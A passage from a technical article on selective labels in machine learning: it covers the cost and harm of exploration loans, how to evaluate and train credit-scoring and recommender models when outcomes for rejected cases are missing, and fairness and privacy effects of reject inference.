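Finding the best method takes longer to pay for itself. Bias-aware self-learning earned an estimated $2.97 extra per loan, so it would take about 39,000 loans to cover the same cost, roughly the number of accepted applications in the team's training data. A lender with a few thousand customers a year would probably do better with a smaller experiment.

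### When the person accepted pays the price

The calculation leaves out the effects on borrowers. About 670 of the people Monedo approved at random repaid, and most of them got a loan they would otherwise have been refused. About 1,300 fell at least three months behind, and many of them would not have had that debt under Monedo's usual rules.

A bad loan can also make the next one more likely to fail. *Self-Fulfilling Credit Scores* (Duarte and Fonseca, 2026) studied people on either side of a 14-day cut-off that determines whether an additional credit inquiry counts against them. An extra counted inquiry lowered credit scores by five points on average. It had no effect on default among people with clean records, but raised default over the next two years by 3.2 percentage points among those who already had negative marks.

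The lender's decision didn't cause those inquiries, so the study doesn't measure the harm done by an exploration loan. But a default generally lowers a score by far more than one inquiry does, and people accepted for exploration often have negative marks already. They seem to be the people a lower score hurts most. Valdrighi and colleagues include a simple version of this harm in their simulation, where a person's credit score tends to fall after a decision if their chance of repaying is below 50%. The average borrower whom Monedo accepted at random had a chance below 50%.

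Refusing applicants who would have repaid also harms them. Scarone and Baeza-Yates combine both kinds of mistake into a social cost, c × (good applicants refused) + (bad applicants accepted), where c is how much worse it is to refuse a good applicant than to accept a bad one. On the LendingClub data, setting c to 5 instead of 1 lowered the best acceptance threshold from 0.49 to 0.23 and the model's accuracy from 0.973 to 0.961. Lenders that used a high value of c would accept many more low-scoring people as ordinary policy, and would get outcomes for them as a by-product. However, the formula treats a loan that goes bad as a benefit to the borrower, when being pursued for the debt might leave them worse off.

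In some settings, accepting cases at random would do too much harm. To improve a model, a court can't release a random 1% of the defendants it considers dangerous, and the victims of any resulting crime would have had no say in the decision.

In other settings, whether exploration is acceptable depends on what "accepting" a case involves. At the Allegheny County hotline, it means investigating a family whose referral a call worker would have dismissed. This intrudes on the family and takes staff away from more urgent referrals, but it might find a child in danger. In medicine, where doctors learn the final diagnosis only for patients they test, exploration means testing some people who seem healthy. That may be reasonable for a blood test and usually isn't for a biopsy. An employer can explore by interviewing more candidates, which takes up an afternoon of each candidate's time, but the employer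 learns only how they interview.

Limiting the amount at risk helps borrowers too. For example, a lender can offer the low-scoring applicants it accepts a smaller loan with no late fees. But people repay small loans more easily, so the outcomes will make applicants who are normally rejected look safer than they would be with ordinary loans.

### What a small sample can teach

The share of rejected applicants who would default is the most useful thing to learn, and it can be estimated from a sample much smaller than Monedo's. If the true rate is 66%, the standard error is 1.1 percentage points with 1,967 loans, 2.1 with 500 and 3.3 with 200. Based on the estimated total of $117,000, Monedo's random loans cost about $60 each, so 500 would cost about $30,000 and 200 about $12,000.

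At the British lender, knowing that rate alone gave most of the improvement that knowing everyone's real outcomes would have given, and a few hundred loans would have been enough to estimate it. Choosing between two scoring models with similar AUCs, or training a model with thousands of features, would take more loans than that.

Worst-case training sets a limit on how fast the chance of repayment can change, and a small sample can also be used to estimate that limit. Valdrighi and colleagues estimated a cautious upper limit from simulated applicants whom the lender accepted at random. The true value was 0.15.

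| Applicants accepted at random | Estimated upper limit |
|---|---|
| 200 | 0.457 |
| 1,000 | 0.331 |
| 2,000 | 0.287 |
| 10,000 | 0.207 |

The estimate from 2,000 applicants was nearly twice the true value, yet using it raised the final loss by only 0.001. The model's weights were further from those of a model trained with every outcome known (a distance of 0.363 instead of 0.212), but still closer than the competing methods' weights. The estimate assumed that repayment follows a logistic curve, which wasn't true of the simulated applicants, so it is best seen as a rule of thumb that happened to work. With more features, the estimate would need more applicants.

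A lender that can't justify lending to its worst applicants can explore just below its threshold and move down in steps. If the threshold is a credit score of 660, it might accept 5% of applicants with scores from 640 to 659. If those loans do well enough, it can lower the threshold and try the next 20 points. The lender never lends far below the scores it already has data on, and it can stop as soon as the results are poor. But it learns nothing about applicants with scores of 550, so its predictions for them remain extrapolations. If a creditworthy group with low scores is separated from the threshold by a group that isn't creditworthy, this method will never find it.

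Recommenders can usually include a uniform sample because showing a user one bad item does little harm. The Kuaishou logs described earlier cover 9.4 million requests from 42,000 users. Replacing one video with a random candidate in one of every 1,000 requests would give about 9,400 outcomes, close to the 10,000 that Google considers enough for measurement, and each user would see about one random video for every 4,000 they watched. Most of the random videos would not appeal to the viewer. If only 1% did, the sample would contain about 94 good cases, enough to check whether the model scores unsuitable videos too high, but far too few to learn which obscure videos people would enjoy.

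## Testing a model on the cases it would reject

An operator usually tests a new model on recent cases kept out of training. These are all selected cases, so the test leaves out the kinds of candidate the operator has been rejecting. A model can pass such a test and still be unfit for use, as with the Twitter model that ranked a Tweet in another language first for 76% of users. The same test can also fail to show the benefit of a fix that works.

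Suppose the news app has 1,000 candidate articles for a reader. The reader doesn't know the language of 900 of them and would open 20 of the other 100. One model scores articles by language alone and another by relevance alone. If the app tests both on the 100 articles in the reader's language, the language-only model gives them all the same score, so its AUC is 0.5. The relevance-only model might get 0.7. Over all 1,000 articles, the language-only model's AUC is 0.96, because each article the reader would open scores higher than the 900 foreign ones and ties with the 80 unopened ones in the reader's language. The relevance-only model stays at about 0.7 if it scores the foreign articles about the same as those 80.

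Suppose the app adds foreign articles to the relevance model's training data as negatives, and the model learns to use an article's language in its predictions. This can't raise its AUC on shown articles, because they are all in the same language. The AUC may even fall a little if the extra data make the model less precise about relevance. A team that used only this test would discard the improvement.

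Retraining doesn't correct the test, because each round's test cases come from the cases selected in the previous round. In Scarone and Baeza-Yates's retraining experiments, the model's accuracy rose while its ability to screen out defaulters collapsed.

### How far off the estimates are

Kozodoi and colleagues measured the error with their simulated lender. They took the applicants a model ranked safest and calculated the share who would default, averaged over acceptance rates from 20% to 40%. The share was 1.4% when measured on held-out accepted applicants and 21% when measured on a sample of all applicants.

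Both figures describe the same model. The first is for the safest people in a group that an earlier model had already picked for safety, while in use the model has to find safe people among all applicants. The team simulated different acceptance rates in a population where 30% of applicants were good. Even a perfect model would average about 7% in such a population, because a lender that accepts 40% of applicants has to take some bad ones. So no model could have achieved the estimated 1.4%.

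Monedo's randomly approved loans allowed the same comparison on real data. The table shows the typical error (root mean square) of four methods for estimating a scorecard's performance, measured against its performance on the random loans.

| How the lender tests the model | Error in AUC | Error in the share of bad loans |
|---|---|---|
| On accepted applicants only | 0.123 | 3.6 points |
| On accepted applicants, reweighted | 0.128 | 3.2 points |
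| Doubly robust estimate | not available | 11.7 points |
| Bayesian evaluation | 0.011 | 1.3 points |

The doubly robust estimate combines reweighting with a second model that predicts the loss on each loan. It works only for measures that a lender can calculate one loan at a time, which excludes AUC.

An error of 0.123 is about seven times the gain in AUC from bias-aware self-learning, the best training method in the same study. The error wouldn't change which model looked best if it were the same for every model, but it may not be. It can also make a model look better than it is on one measure and worse on another. Accepted applicants default less than others, so a model's loans look too safe. These applicants also resemble each other in the features that the old scorecard relied on, which makes them harder to rank and can lower AUC.

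Kozodoi and colleagues estimated how much a lender gains from better testing when it uses the results to choose an acceptance rate between 10% and 50%. Under the loan terms they had assumed for bias-aware self-learning, which earned $2.97 more per loan, Bayesian evaluation earned $29.27 more. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's maximum gain from better testing of 5.67 cents per dollar lent, or about $21 on a $375 loan. By either figure, better testing gained the lender much more than bias-aware self-learning did. Better testing made little difference when defaults cost the lender almost nothing or almost everything, because every way of testing then recommended the same acceptance rate.

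### Drawing the missing outcomes at random

Bayesian evaluation adds the rejected applicants to the test and guesses their outcomes many times over:

1. The lender collects accepted applicants with known outcomes and rejected applicants without them. Both groups should come from the same period, in the same proportions as among all applicants.
2. It gives each rejected applicant a prior, which is an estimated chance of default. This can be the score that led to the rejection or a score from the current scorecard.
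3. It draws a random outcome for each rejected applicant. Someone with a prior of 30% counts as bad in about 30% of draws.
4. It calculates the chosen measure, such as AUC, for the new model on both groups together.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 with new draws and averages the results, stopping when another draw barely changes the average.

Suppose a new model would approve 100 people from the test set. The lender had accepted 60 of them, of whom 6 defaulted, and had rejected the other 40, whose prior default probabilities average 30%. Testing only on the accepted applicants gives a default rate of 10%. Bayesian evaluation expects 12 more defaults among the other 40, raising the rate to 18%. The lender could calculate a simple rate like this by adding up the priors, but it needs to draw outcomes for measures such as AUC, which depend on how each good applicant ranks against each bad one.

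A model's guesses about rejected applicants add nothing to its own training, because refitting to them gives back the same model. The guesses can still improve a test of the model, because a test on accepted applicants leaves out the riskier people, and even rough guesses put them back in about the right numbers.

### When the prior is wrong

In the example, suppose the 40 rejected applicants would default at a rate of 30%. The true figure is then 18%, and the test on accepted applicants is 8 points too low. Because rejected applicants make up 40% of the group, a prior that is wrong by 10 points moves the Bayesian estimate by only 4 points. The estimate is therefore more accurate than the ordinary test as long as the average prior is between 10% and 50%.

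Kozodoi and colleagues distorted the priors in their simulation by flipping some of them at random and by shifting them all up or down. Bayesian evaluation remained more accurate than testing on accepted applicants even when the distortion was severe. Bayesian evaluation became less accurate when the simulated lender overruled its scorecard for unrecorded reasons, but it still did better than testing on accepted applicants. Under those conditions, testing on accepted applicants was wrong by 21 points on average and the doubly robust estimate by more than 10.

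With priors from a real scorecard, the average error in the simulation was close to zero, but a typical estimate was still about 9 points off. A lender makes only one estimate at a time, so the typical error matters more to it than the average error.

The method can favour the wrong model when a lender uses it to choose between models, because the drawn outcomes follow the old scorecard. A new model whose predictions for rejected applicants match the old scorecard's will tend to score better than one that corrects a mistake in it. In the news app, priors from the old model would imply that readers open many foreign articles, and the test would penalise a model that predicted fewer.

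Most of the published evidence is about estimating how well a given model performs, and less is about picking the better of two. Bias-aware self-learning does use Bayesian evaluation to decide when to stop adding rejected applicants. In Monedo's data, that rule improved results slightly, lowering the share of bad loans from 22.5% to 22.1% and raising AUC from 0.816 to 0.817.

This experiment could not have detected an error in AUC much smaller than 0.011, given the standard error of the AUC on Monedo's random loans. The 0.011 error comes from one company whose old scores happened to be good priors.

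### Checks that need no outcomes

Twitter had no usable priors for Tweets that nobody had seen. Virani and colleagues first counted every unseen Tweet as bad and measured how many of the known good Tweets a model retrieved. This failed because good models found good Tweets that Twitter had never shown, and the measure counted those as mistakes.

They then examined what each model retrieved by comparing every user in a sample with every Tweet in another sample and looking at the top-ranked Tweets. They treated the share of users whose top Tweet was in another language as a possible sign of a problem. They also checked for popularity by measuring the correlation between how popular an item is and how often it appears in users' top five.

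The check should cover as much of the real pool as possible. If one unsuitable item in 100,000 gets a very high score by mistake, a sample of 10,000 items has only about a 10% chance of including such an item. The warning sign also stops being informative once a team adds a rule for it, such as blocking Tweets in other languages.

An operator can also plant cases that it knows are bad and count how many get through. *When Inputs Receive No Score* (2026), which evaluates systems that decide which events from the open web to admit, divides the number of bad inputs admitted by the total number of bad inputs, including those that never received a score. This rate can be much lower than the rate at which the model accepts the bad inputs it scores. Suppose a shop plants 1,000 bad items, an earlier step drops 900 of them, and the model accepts 30 of the remaining 100. The system admitted 3% of the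 bad items, but the model admitted 30% of those it scored. The model would let many more through if the earlier step dropped fewer.

Planted cases cover only the faults that somebody thought of. They can also miss a low pass rate, which matters in a large pool. If none of 1,000 planted cases gets through, the true pass rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, which would let through 300,000 items in a pool of 100 million bad ones.

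Lenders have a check of their own, the swap set. It consists of the people whom the new model would accept and the old one would reject, together with those for whom the reverse is true. The lender knows the outcomes of customers who lose their places, and the kickout measure of Kozodoi and colleagues uses only those:

kickout = (K_B / p − K_G / (1 − p)) / (S_B / p)

S_B is the number of bad customers in the test set that the old model accepts, and p is the share of bad customers among everyone it accepts. K_B and K_G are the numbers of bad and good customers that the old model accepts but the new model rejects. Among the customers the old model accepts, kickout is 1 if the new model rejects all the bad ones and no good ones, −1 if it rejects all the good ones and no bad ones, and 0 if it rejects customers at random.

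Suppose the old model accepts 1,000 customers, 100 of them bad, and the new model rejects 200 of these customers, 40 of them bad. Kickout is (400 − 178) / 1,000, or 0.22, which is a good score even if the new model accepts more bad customers overall. For example, if 30% of the 200 people who replace the rejected customers would default, the number of bad customers rises from 100 to 120. The new model is better only if fewer than 40 of the 200 replacements default. The lender can estimate that number roughly from the old scorecard, or more accurately by lending to a random 50 of them. Ribeiro and Raimundo also found that kickout varies greatly with the acceptance rate, so a single value can mislead.

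When comparing two models, the only missing outcomes that matter are those in the swap set, the applicants one model would approve and the other would reject. Suppose two models would each approve 400 of 1,000 previously rejected applicants, and 350 of those are the same people. The shared applicants add the same number of defaults to both models, so the models' defaults in this group can differ by at most 50, even though each model could have anywhere from 0 to 400. If one model has 60 fewer defaults among applicants with known outcomes, it has fewer overall, whatever the missing outcomes are. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) uses this reasoning to give an exact test of whether the labels collected so far are enough to determine which of several classifiers is best.

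### Data that allow a fairer test

Testing a model on a random sample of all candidates with known outcomes avoids most of these problems, and the sample doesn't have to be large. If 66% of applicants are bad, as at Monedo, testing on 200 random loans gives an AUC of 0.8 a standard error of about 0.03, a quarter of the error from testing on Monedo's accepted applicants. Few researchers have had such a sample. Kozodoi and colleagues note that most studies of reject inference tested their methods on accepted applicants, so much of that literature is hard to trust, whether it finds that reject inference helps or that it doesn't.

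Kuaishou has released several public datasets for recommenders. KuaiRand includes videos that the app showed at random, and KuaiRec has nearly complete reactions from a small group of users to a small set of videos. RecFlow records the videos that each stage of the system dropped. Its last two weeks contain about 115 recorded candidates for every video a user saw, and these candidates include every video that reached the ranking stage. RecFlow measures recall on them, so a model has to find the good videos among the kinds of candidate it would face in use.

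RecFlow's samples need weights. In those two weeks, the team saved 40 of the 5,000 videos that pre-ranking dropped from each request, so each saved video represents 125. If one of the 40 scores higher than a video the user watched to the end, about 125 of the 5,000 probably do. Without weights, the evaluation would count one ranking error instead of about 125.

The dropped videos in RecFlow have no reactions from users, only a record of the stage that removed them. A high score on RecFlow may therefore mean that a model has learned to imitate Kuaishou's system. A random sample such as KuaiRand's is smaller and contains few videos that people enjoy, but it records how users actually reacted.

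When people make the decisions, researchers can use differences in their leniency instead of a random sample. Lakkaraju and colleagues suggested this for bail. Suppose a court assigns cases to judges at random, and the most lenient judge releases 90% of defendants while a stricter one releases 70%. To test a model against the stricter judge, researchers take the people the lenient judge released and remove those the model considers riskiest, until 70% of the lenient judge's cases remain. They then compare how often these people and those the stricter judge released failed to return to court. The method can't test a model that would release more than 90%, and it assumes the model would also detain the 10% whom the lenient judge detained.

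In medicine, experts can sometimes estimate an outcome that treatment decisions have hidden. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) tests a model of neurological recovery on two groups of patients, using real outcomes for the certain cases and experts' estimates for the uncertain ones. Scoring the groups separately shows how much of the model's apparent quality depends on the estimates.

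### What an operator can prove

In Mansouri's example, the operator knows only a quarter of the outcomes in a pool, and half of those are good. A model that always predicts "good" and one that always predicts "bad" are each wrong on half the known cases. If every hidden outcome is good, the first model is wrong on 12.5% of all cases and the second on 87.5%. If every hidden outcome is bad, the figures are reversed. The known cases alone therefore can't prove which model is better, however many there are.

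If an operator assumes a limit, Γ, on how far the odds of a good outcome can differ between selected and discarded cases with the same features, it can calculate a range of possible losses for each model. Under that assumption, a model is safe enough if the top of its range is below the highest loss the operator will accept. One model is better than another if its whole range lies below the other's.

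More data of the same kind narrows the range only up to a point. In Mansouri's simulations with Γ = 2, increasing the number of records from 1,000 to 100,000 reduced the average width of the proven range from 0.614 to 0.147, but the part of the width due to hidden outcomes stayed at 0.095.

Mansouri then tested the approach on LendingClub loans with known outcomes by hiding about 55% of the outcomes, in a way that depended on the outcomes themselves. Three models and 20 ways of hiding outcomes gave 60 comparisons, each based on the average loss over the worst 5% of cases. With Γ set to 3, its true value, the method got 37 comparisons right and left 23 undecided. With Γ set to 1, which assumes that hidden cases are like visible ones, it gave an answer every time. Across these 60 comparisons and another 60 based on the worst 10% of cases, 16 of its 120 answers were wrong.

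The operator can't determine Γ from the records, so has to justify it from outside knowledge or an exploration sample. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* similarly derives a range when the people making the decisions saw unrecorded information, and gives a single answer only when outcomes are missing at random and overlap holds. *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (2026) calculates an upper limit on the error that selection causes in medical models. In its simulations, existing methods made models look much safer than they were.

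When a range is too wide to support a decision, recovering a few hidden outcomes can narrow it. Mansouri recommends first looking up cases where the outcome is uncertain and would change the loss a lot. With squared error, a score of 0.5 has a loss of 0.25 whether the outcome is good or bad, so the operator learns nothing about the model's loss by looking it up. A score of 0.95 has a loss of 0.0025 if the outcome is good and 0.90 if it is bad. In the LendingClub test, looking up 16% of the hidden outcomes in this order removed 61% of the ambiguity, compared with 16% for a random choice. Exploring mainly where the model is unsure can be sensible for training, but an operator that does this would learn little about the model's worst errors.

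A narrow range of possible losses isn't a sign of a good model. A model that gives everyone a score of 0.5 has a squared error of exactly 0.25 on every case, whatever the outcome. Its range has zero width, but it is useless for choosing anyone.

Mansouri also compared the three models on LendingClub's 2012 applications. A logistic regression that counted each default twice in training was the best at avoiding large errors when judged on accepted applicants. It came last when judged on all applicants with Γ set to 1, with an average loss of 0.813 over the worst 5%, against 0.805 for ordinary logistic regression and 0.733 for boosted trees. These estimates show how easily the order can change, but not which model is best. LendingClub made no loans to applicants with scores below 660, so the figures for them come from extending a trend seen among borrowers. Checking those figures would have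 required LendingClub to lend to some of these applicants.

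## How much discarded data to add, and what it does to the other predictions

An operator with a fair test can also use it to decide how many discarded cases to add and how much weight to give them. Adding some but not all is usually best, because discarded cases with guessed labels add errors as well as information. Adding them also changes the model's predictions for all other candidates, including those the operator would have selected anyway.

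### A best amount between none and all

Bi and colleagues varied the weight of the labels that a language model had generated for unshown items on Taobao. They trained the pre-ranking model on a loss with two parts:

L = L_clicks + λ L_generated

Each part of the loss is an average over its own set of items, and λ sets the weight of the generated labels. AUC was highest with λ between 0.1 and 1 and lower outside that range. Training on the generated labels alone, without the real clicks, cut the top-three hit rate from 0.525 to 0.369.

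λ overstates the influence of the generated labels, because each one also has a confidence weight. The weights of a user's 32 predicted interests add up to at most 1, so they average 0.03 or less, and the real clicks probably count far more even when λ is 1. When Bi and colleagues gave every generated label a weight of 1 instead, the best λ was lower and AUC fell faster above it. They conclude that the confidence weights limit the damage from unreliable labels. Some of this difference would appear even if the weights didn't have this benefit, because removing them multiplies the influence of the generated labels by about 30. But the best AUC was also higher with the weights, which a change of scale wouldn't explain.

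Adding too many discarded cases does harm partly because the push each item labeled bad exerts on the model equals the item's current score. Suppose an operator labels 1,000 discarded items as bad, but 50 of them are good. If the model scores the 950 bad items at 0.001 and the 50 good ones at 0.3, the bad items exert a combined push of about 1, while the good items exert a push of 15 in the wrong direction. Adding more such items increases the harmful push, while the number of real outcomes that oppose it stays the same.

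Kozodoi and colleagues studied this trade-off in their simulated lending market. They used maximum mean discrepancy to measure how much the mix of applicants in the training data differed from the mix among all applicants, with 0 meaning the two were the same. The discrepancy was about 0.60 when the lender trained only on accepted applicants. It fell to about 0 when the lender added all the rejected applicants, whether it labelled them all bad, used a hard cutoff or used parcelling. All three methods improved AUC, but on the other three performance measures only some of them beat ignoring the rejected applicants.

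The team also ran many versions of bias-aware self-learning, which labels only some of the rejected applicants. The versions with the best trade-offs labelled between 3% and 42% of them and left the discrepancy between 0.15 and 0.40. The most accurate models used about 9% of rejected applicants, or about 3% when the team measured accuracy by the squared error of predicted probabilities. Versions that labelled only 1% to 3% did worse than these but better than the three methods that labelled everyone. In the team's main simulation, where the method recovered about a quarter of the loss from selection, it reduced the discrepancy by less than 4%.

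These percentages depend on how accurate the labels are. Kozodoi and colleagues point out that with correct labels, adding every rejected applicant would be best. An operator should therefore use all the real outcomes from an exploration sample and limit only the guessed ones. The team found the best amounts by testing on a representative sample with known outcomes. A lender that tested on accepted applicants instead would probably add too few rejected ones, because that test doesn't show the benefit.

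How the added cases are labelled may matter more than how many are added. Ribeiro and Raimundo added 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 rejected applicants per round and labelled between 7% and 40% of them bad. The number added per round made no clear difference, but both AUC and average kickout fell as the share labelled bad rose. Both measures use only accepted applicants' outcomes, so the result doesn't establish what share of rejected applicants should be labelled bad.

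### How the mix changes predicted probabilities

Logistic regression with a constant term predicts, on average, the same default rate as its training data. For the German bank's borrowers, that rate was 4.2%. Adding the bank's 5,780 rejected applicants would raise it to 61% if they were all labelled bad, or to 14% if 21% of them were, which is five times the borrowers' rate. These choices could produce similar rankings of applicants but very different decisions at a lender that accepts everyone with at least a 90% predicted chance of repaying.

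There is an exact correction for one common case. Suppose an operator knows which cases are bad but has so many that it trains on a random fraction w of them, along with all the good cases. Take 10 good cases and 100 bad ones, with w = 0.1. The training data then contain 10 of each, so the model predicts q = 0.5, although the true share of good cases is 10 in 110. Dropping nine tenths of the bad cases has multiplied the odds of a good outcome by 10. Multiplying the odds by w reverses this:

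p / (1 − p) = w × q / (1 − q)

Solving for p gives

p = q / (q + (1 − q) / w)

With q = 0.5 and w = 0.1, p is 0.5 / 5.5, or 0.09. The correction keeps the candidates in the same order, so it doesn't change the AUC or which candidates a top-k rule selects. It matters when the operator compares the score with a fixed probability or multiplies it by a price.

The formula doesn't work if the operator chose the negatives by score. Suppose a shop keeps half of the negatives that its old model scored highly and 5% of the rest. The new model gives a probability of 0.5 to an item the old model scored highly and 0.6 to an item it didn't. The correct probabilities are 0.33 and 0.07, so the new model ranks the two items in the wrong order, and no single value of w can fix that.

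If the operator knows the rate w at which it kept each negative, it can instead weight that negative by 1/w in training. With JD's sampling rates of 40%, 1% and 0.1%, the weights would be 2.5, 100 and 1,000. This restores the original mix but brings back the huge influence of early discards that JD was trying to avoid. The rate is often unknown for negatives found by searching for the hardest ones, so the operator would need to recalibrate the scores on a random sample with real outcomes.

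The formula corrects for sampling but not for false labels. If an operator labels discarded cases as bad without observing their outcomes, the formula gives the share of cases labelled good rather than the share that are actually good. In the earlier lending example, even a perfect correction for sampling would put the estimated share of good cases among applicants with short credit histories at 9% instead of 90%.

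Adding discards to the training data can weaken predictions for good candidates even when the discards are labelled correctly. Twitter's model, for example, lost most of its ability to rank Tweets that people had seen. The operator therefore needs to test separately how well the model rejects poor candidates and how well it ranks good ones.

### When the log format reveals the label

Operators often log selected and discarded cases in different ways. Mansouri documents several such differences in LendingClub's data. If most discarded cases are labelled "bad", a model can do well in training by recognising the record's format.

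| Field | Funded loans | Declined applications |
|---|---|---|
| Credit score | Midpoint of a range | The applicant's score |
| Amount | The loan, which LendingClub may have reduced | The amount the applicant requested |
| Purpose | A fixed category | A title in free text |
| Date | Month of funding | Date of application |

Mansouri trained a model on the recorded fields, excluding the date, to predict whether LendingClub had funded an application, and its AUC was 0.994. LendingClub's minimum score of 660 explains part of this, but about 40% of the declined applications in the 2012 data had scores of 660 or more. To reach 0.994 overall, the model must have had an AUC of at least 0.986 when telling these applications from funded ones. LendingClub's other lending rules may account for some of that, but the different formats probably helped.

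The credit scores could give a model a shortcut. The lowest score among funded loans is 662, the midpoint of 660 to 664. If all the ranges are five points wide, every funded loan has a score ending in 2 or 7. A set of decision trees could then learn that 667 is a good score and 665 is a bad one.

In use, the model would score many good applicants too low, because a new applicant has an exact score and a requested amount, just like the declined applicants in the training data. A test on held-out records wouldn't reveal the problem, and the AUC would probably rise, because those records have the same difference in format.

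The lender can avoid this by saving every application as it stood when the decision was made. With older data, it can convert the exact scores to the same ranges and drop any field it can't make comparable. It should also drop fields that exist only for selected cases. Ribeiro and Raimundo report that an earlier reject inference study on LendingClub data used features a lender could obtain only after approving the loan.

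A model like Mansouri's is a useful check for shortcuts. A high AUC alone doesn't prove there is one, because a lender that follows its scorecard makes predictable decisions. But if a field that played no part in the decisions separates the two groups, the operator should find out why.

### Old discards and rejected people's data

A rejection reflects the rules in force at the time. Suppose a lender required a score of 700 during a recession and now requires 660. If it labels its old rejections as bad, the training data will count applicants who scored 680 as failures only because of the old rule, alongside recent borrowers with the same score who repaid. An item that a shop dropped because it was out of stock is just as misleading as a negative example once it is back on sale.

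Old records are safer to use if the operator knows how it made each decision. Kozodoi and colleagues note that outcomes can still be missing at random after several changes of scorecard, provided the lender documented every change and fully knows its past policy. It helps to store the date, model version, score, threshold and any reason for overruling the score with each discarded case.

Changes in the rules can even be useful, because an older policy may have accepted people whom the current one rejects. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, pool the accepted applicants from every earlier policy to estimate how accurate a model's guesses are for currently rejected people. If each of ten policies gave a certain kind of applicant a 5% chance of acceptance, there is a 40% chance that at least one would accept such a person. Pooling therefore reduces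 the extreme weights that make reweighting unreliable, but it assumes that the relation between features and repayment hasn't changed.

Storage is mainly a problem for recommenders. Kuaishou's logs contain 9.4 million requests from just 42,000 users, and saving all 8,000 candidates that reached pre-ranking in each request would have produced about 75 billion records. A weighted random sample is therefore the practical choice.

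Privacy is the tighter limit for lenders. Of the 2,409 features in Monedo's data, 1,330 came from applicants' bank transactions, 210 described their devices and 82 described their behaviour on the website. A lender that keeps these for rejected applicants holds detailed records about people who never became its customers. Removing names gives only limited protection, because a long series of bank transactions can identify a person.

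The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation allows an organisation to keep personal data in identifiable form only as long as its purposes require. In the United States, Regulation B generally requires lenders to keep consumer credit applications, including rejected ones, for at least 25 months after notifying the applicant of the decision.

Deletion can also create a mismatch in the training data. If loans run for three years and a lender deletes rejected applications after two, the rejected applications from a given period are gone before all the borrowers' outcomes are known. The lender then has to combine borrowers from earlier years with recent rejections, and the model may learn differences between the two periods instead of between the two groups. Keeping a small random sample of rejected applications for longer, with only the features the model needs, would reduce both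 problems.

### Whether reject inference makes lending fairer

Researchers disagree about whether using rejected applicants reduces or increases unfairness between groups. One reason to include them is that people without bank accounts, who generally come from disadvantaged groups, are poorly represented in data on accepted borrowers (*Best Practices for Responsible Machine Learning in Credit Scoring*, 2024). In *Ensuring fairness in credit scoring* (2025), Thompson, Yu and Mues warn that assuming rejected applicants are riskier may amplify past discrimination, though they describe this as an open question. The conference abstract *Reject Inference* makes a similar point about protected groups that are overrepresented among rejected applicants.

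To see how the amplification would work, suppose 20% of the people in each of two groups would default, whether accepted or rejected, but the lender approved 60% of group A and 30% of group B. Suppose also that the new model's inputs distinguish the groups, perhaps through postcodes. The table shows the default rates the model would learn.

| Labels for rejected applicants | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
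| The model's own predictions | 20% | 20% |
| Parcelling with a factor of 1.15 | 21.2% | 22.1% |
| Parcelling with a factor of 1.5 | 24% | 27% |
| All bad | 52% | 76% |

The groups are equally risky, so the differences come entirely from the lender's past decisions. If group B's rejected applicants were riskier, some of the difference would be justified, but the lender can't tell from the records whether they were.

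Mirpourian (2024), in *Tackling Credit Fairness and Missed Business Opportunities with Reject Inference*, argues that reject inference can make lending fairer by finding creditworthy people whom lenders refused by mistake. Women's World Banking, a non-profit that promotes women's access to finance, produced the report with funding from PayPal. One of its methods matches each rejected applicant with accepted applicants who had a similar estimated chance of approval. This could work where prejudiced loan officers turned down some people and approved others with similar records. The lender must have recorded everything relevant to the decision and accepted enough similar people, so the method can't help a group that the lender always rejected.

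*Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova, 2021) provides some evidence in favour of adding rejected applicants to the training data. It uses 7,414 personal loan applications to the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which funded 44.9% of them. People from disadvantaged regions made up 21.7% of applicants but 19.7% of those funded. The paper measures disparity as the difference in average predicted risk between applicants from these regions and the rest. Models that used guessed outcomes for rejected applicants had higher AUCs than all the models trained only on funded loans, and only one of the funded-only models had a lower disparity.

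However, the test's design favoured guessing the missing outcomes. The real outcomes of unfunded applications were unknown, so the team used the recorded features to simulate funding decisions and defaults for everyone. Outcomes were therefore missing at random, the condition under which such guesses are sound. The results might have been different if loan officers had rejected people from disadvantaged regions for unrecorded reasons.

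Coston and colleagues also found that testing only on funded applicants made every method's disparity look smaller than it was. This kind of test is useless for equality of opportunity, a common measure of fairness that compares the share of good applicants a lender accepts in each group. Among accepted applicants that share is always 100%, so every lender appears perfectly fair.

Guessing the missing outcomes can hide a disparity too. For the difference between two groups' repayment rates, Valdrighi and colleagues show that

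measured difference = true difference + r₁ε₁ − r₀ε₀

Here r is the share of a group that the lender rejects, and ε is how much the lender overestimates the repayment rate of those rejected people. Suppose the true difference is 10 percentage points. The lender rejects half of group 1 and overestimates the rejected people's repayment rate by 5 points. It rejects 80% of group 0 and overestimates their rate by 15 points. The measured difference is then 10 + 2.5 − 12 = 0.5 points. A lender that adjusted its model to reduce the measured difference could succeed just by overestimating repayment even more for the people it rejects from group 0.

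Valdrighi and colleagues prove that the true difference stays within a chosen limit if the measured difference and the error term are each at most half that limit. The lender can't calculate the error term without outcomes for some of the people it rejected, which is partly why the researchers' algorithm encourages exploration. Lending to 200 randomly chosen rejected applicants from each group would be enough to detect a gap of roughly 10 percentage points between the groups' default rates, but detecting a smaller gap would take many more loans.
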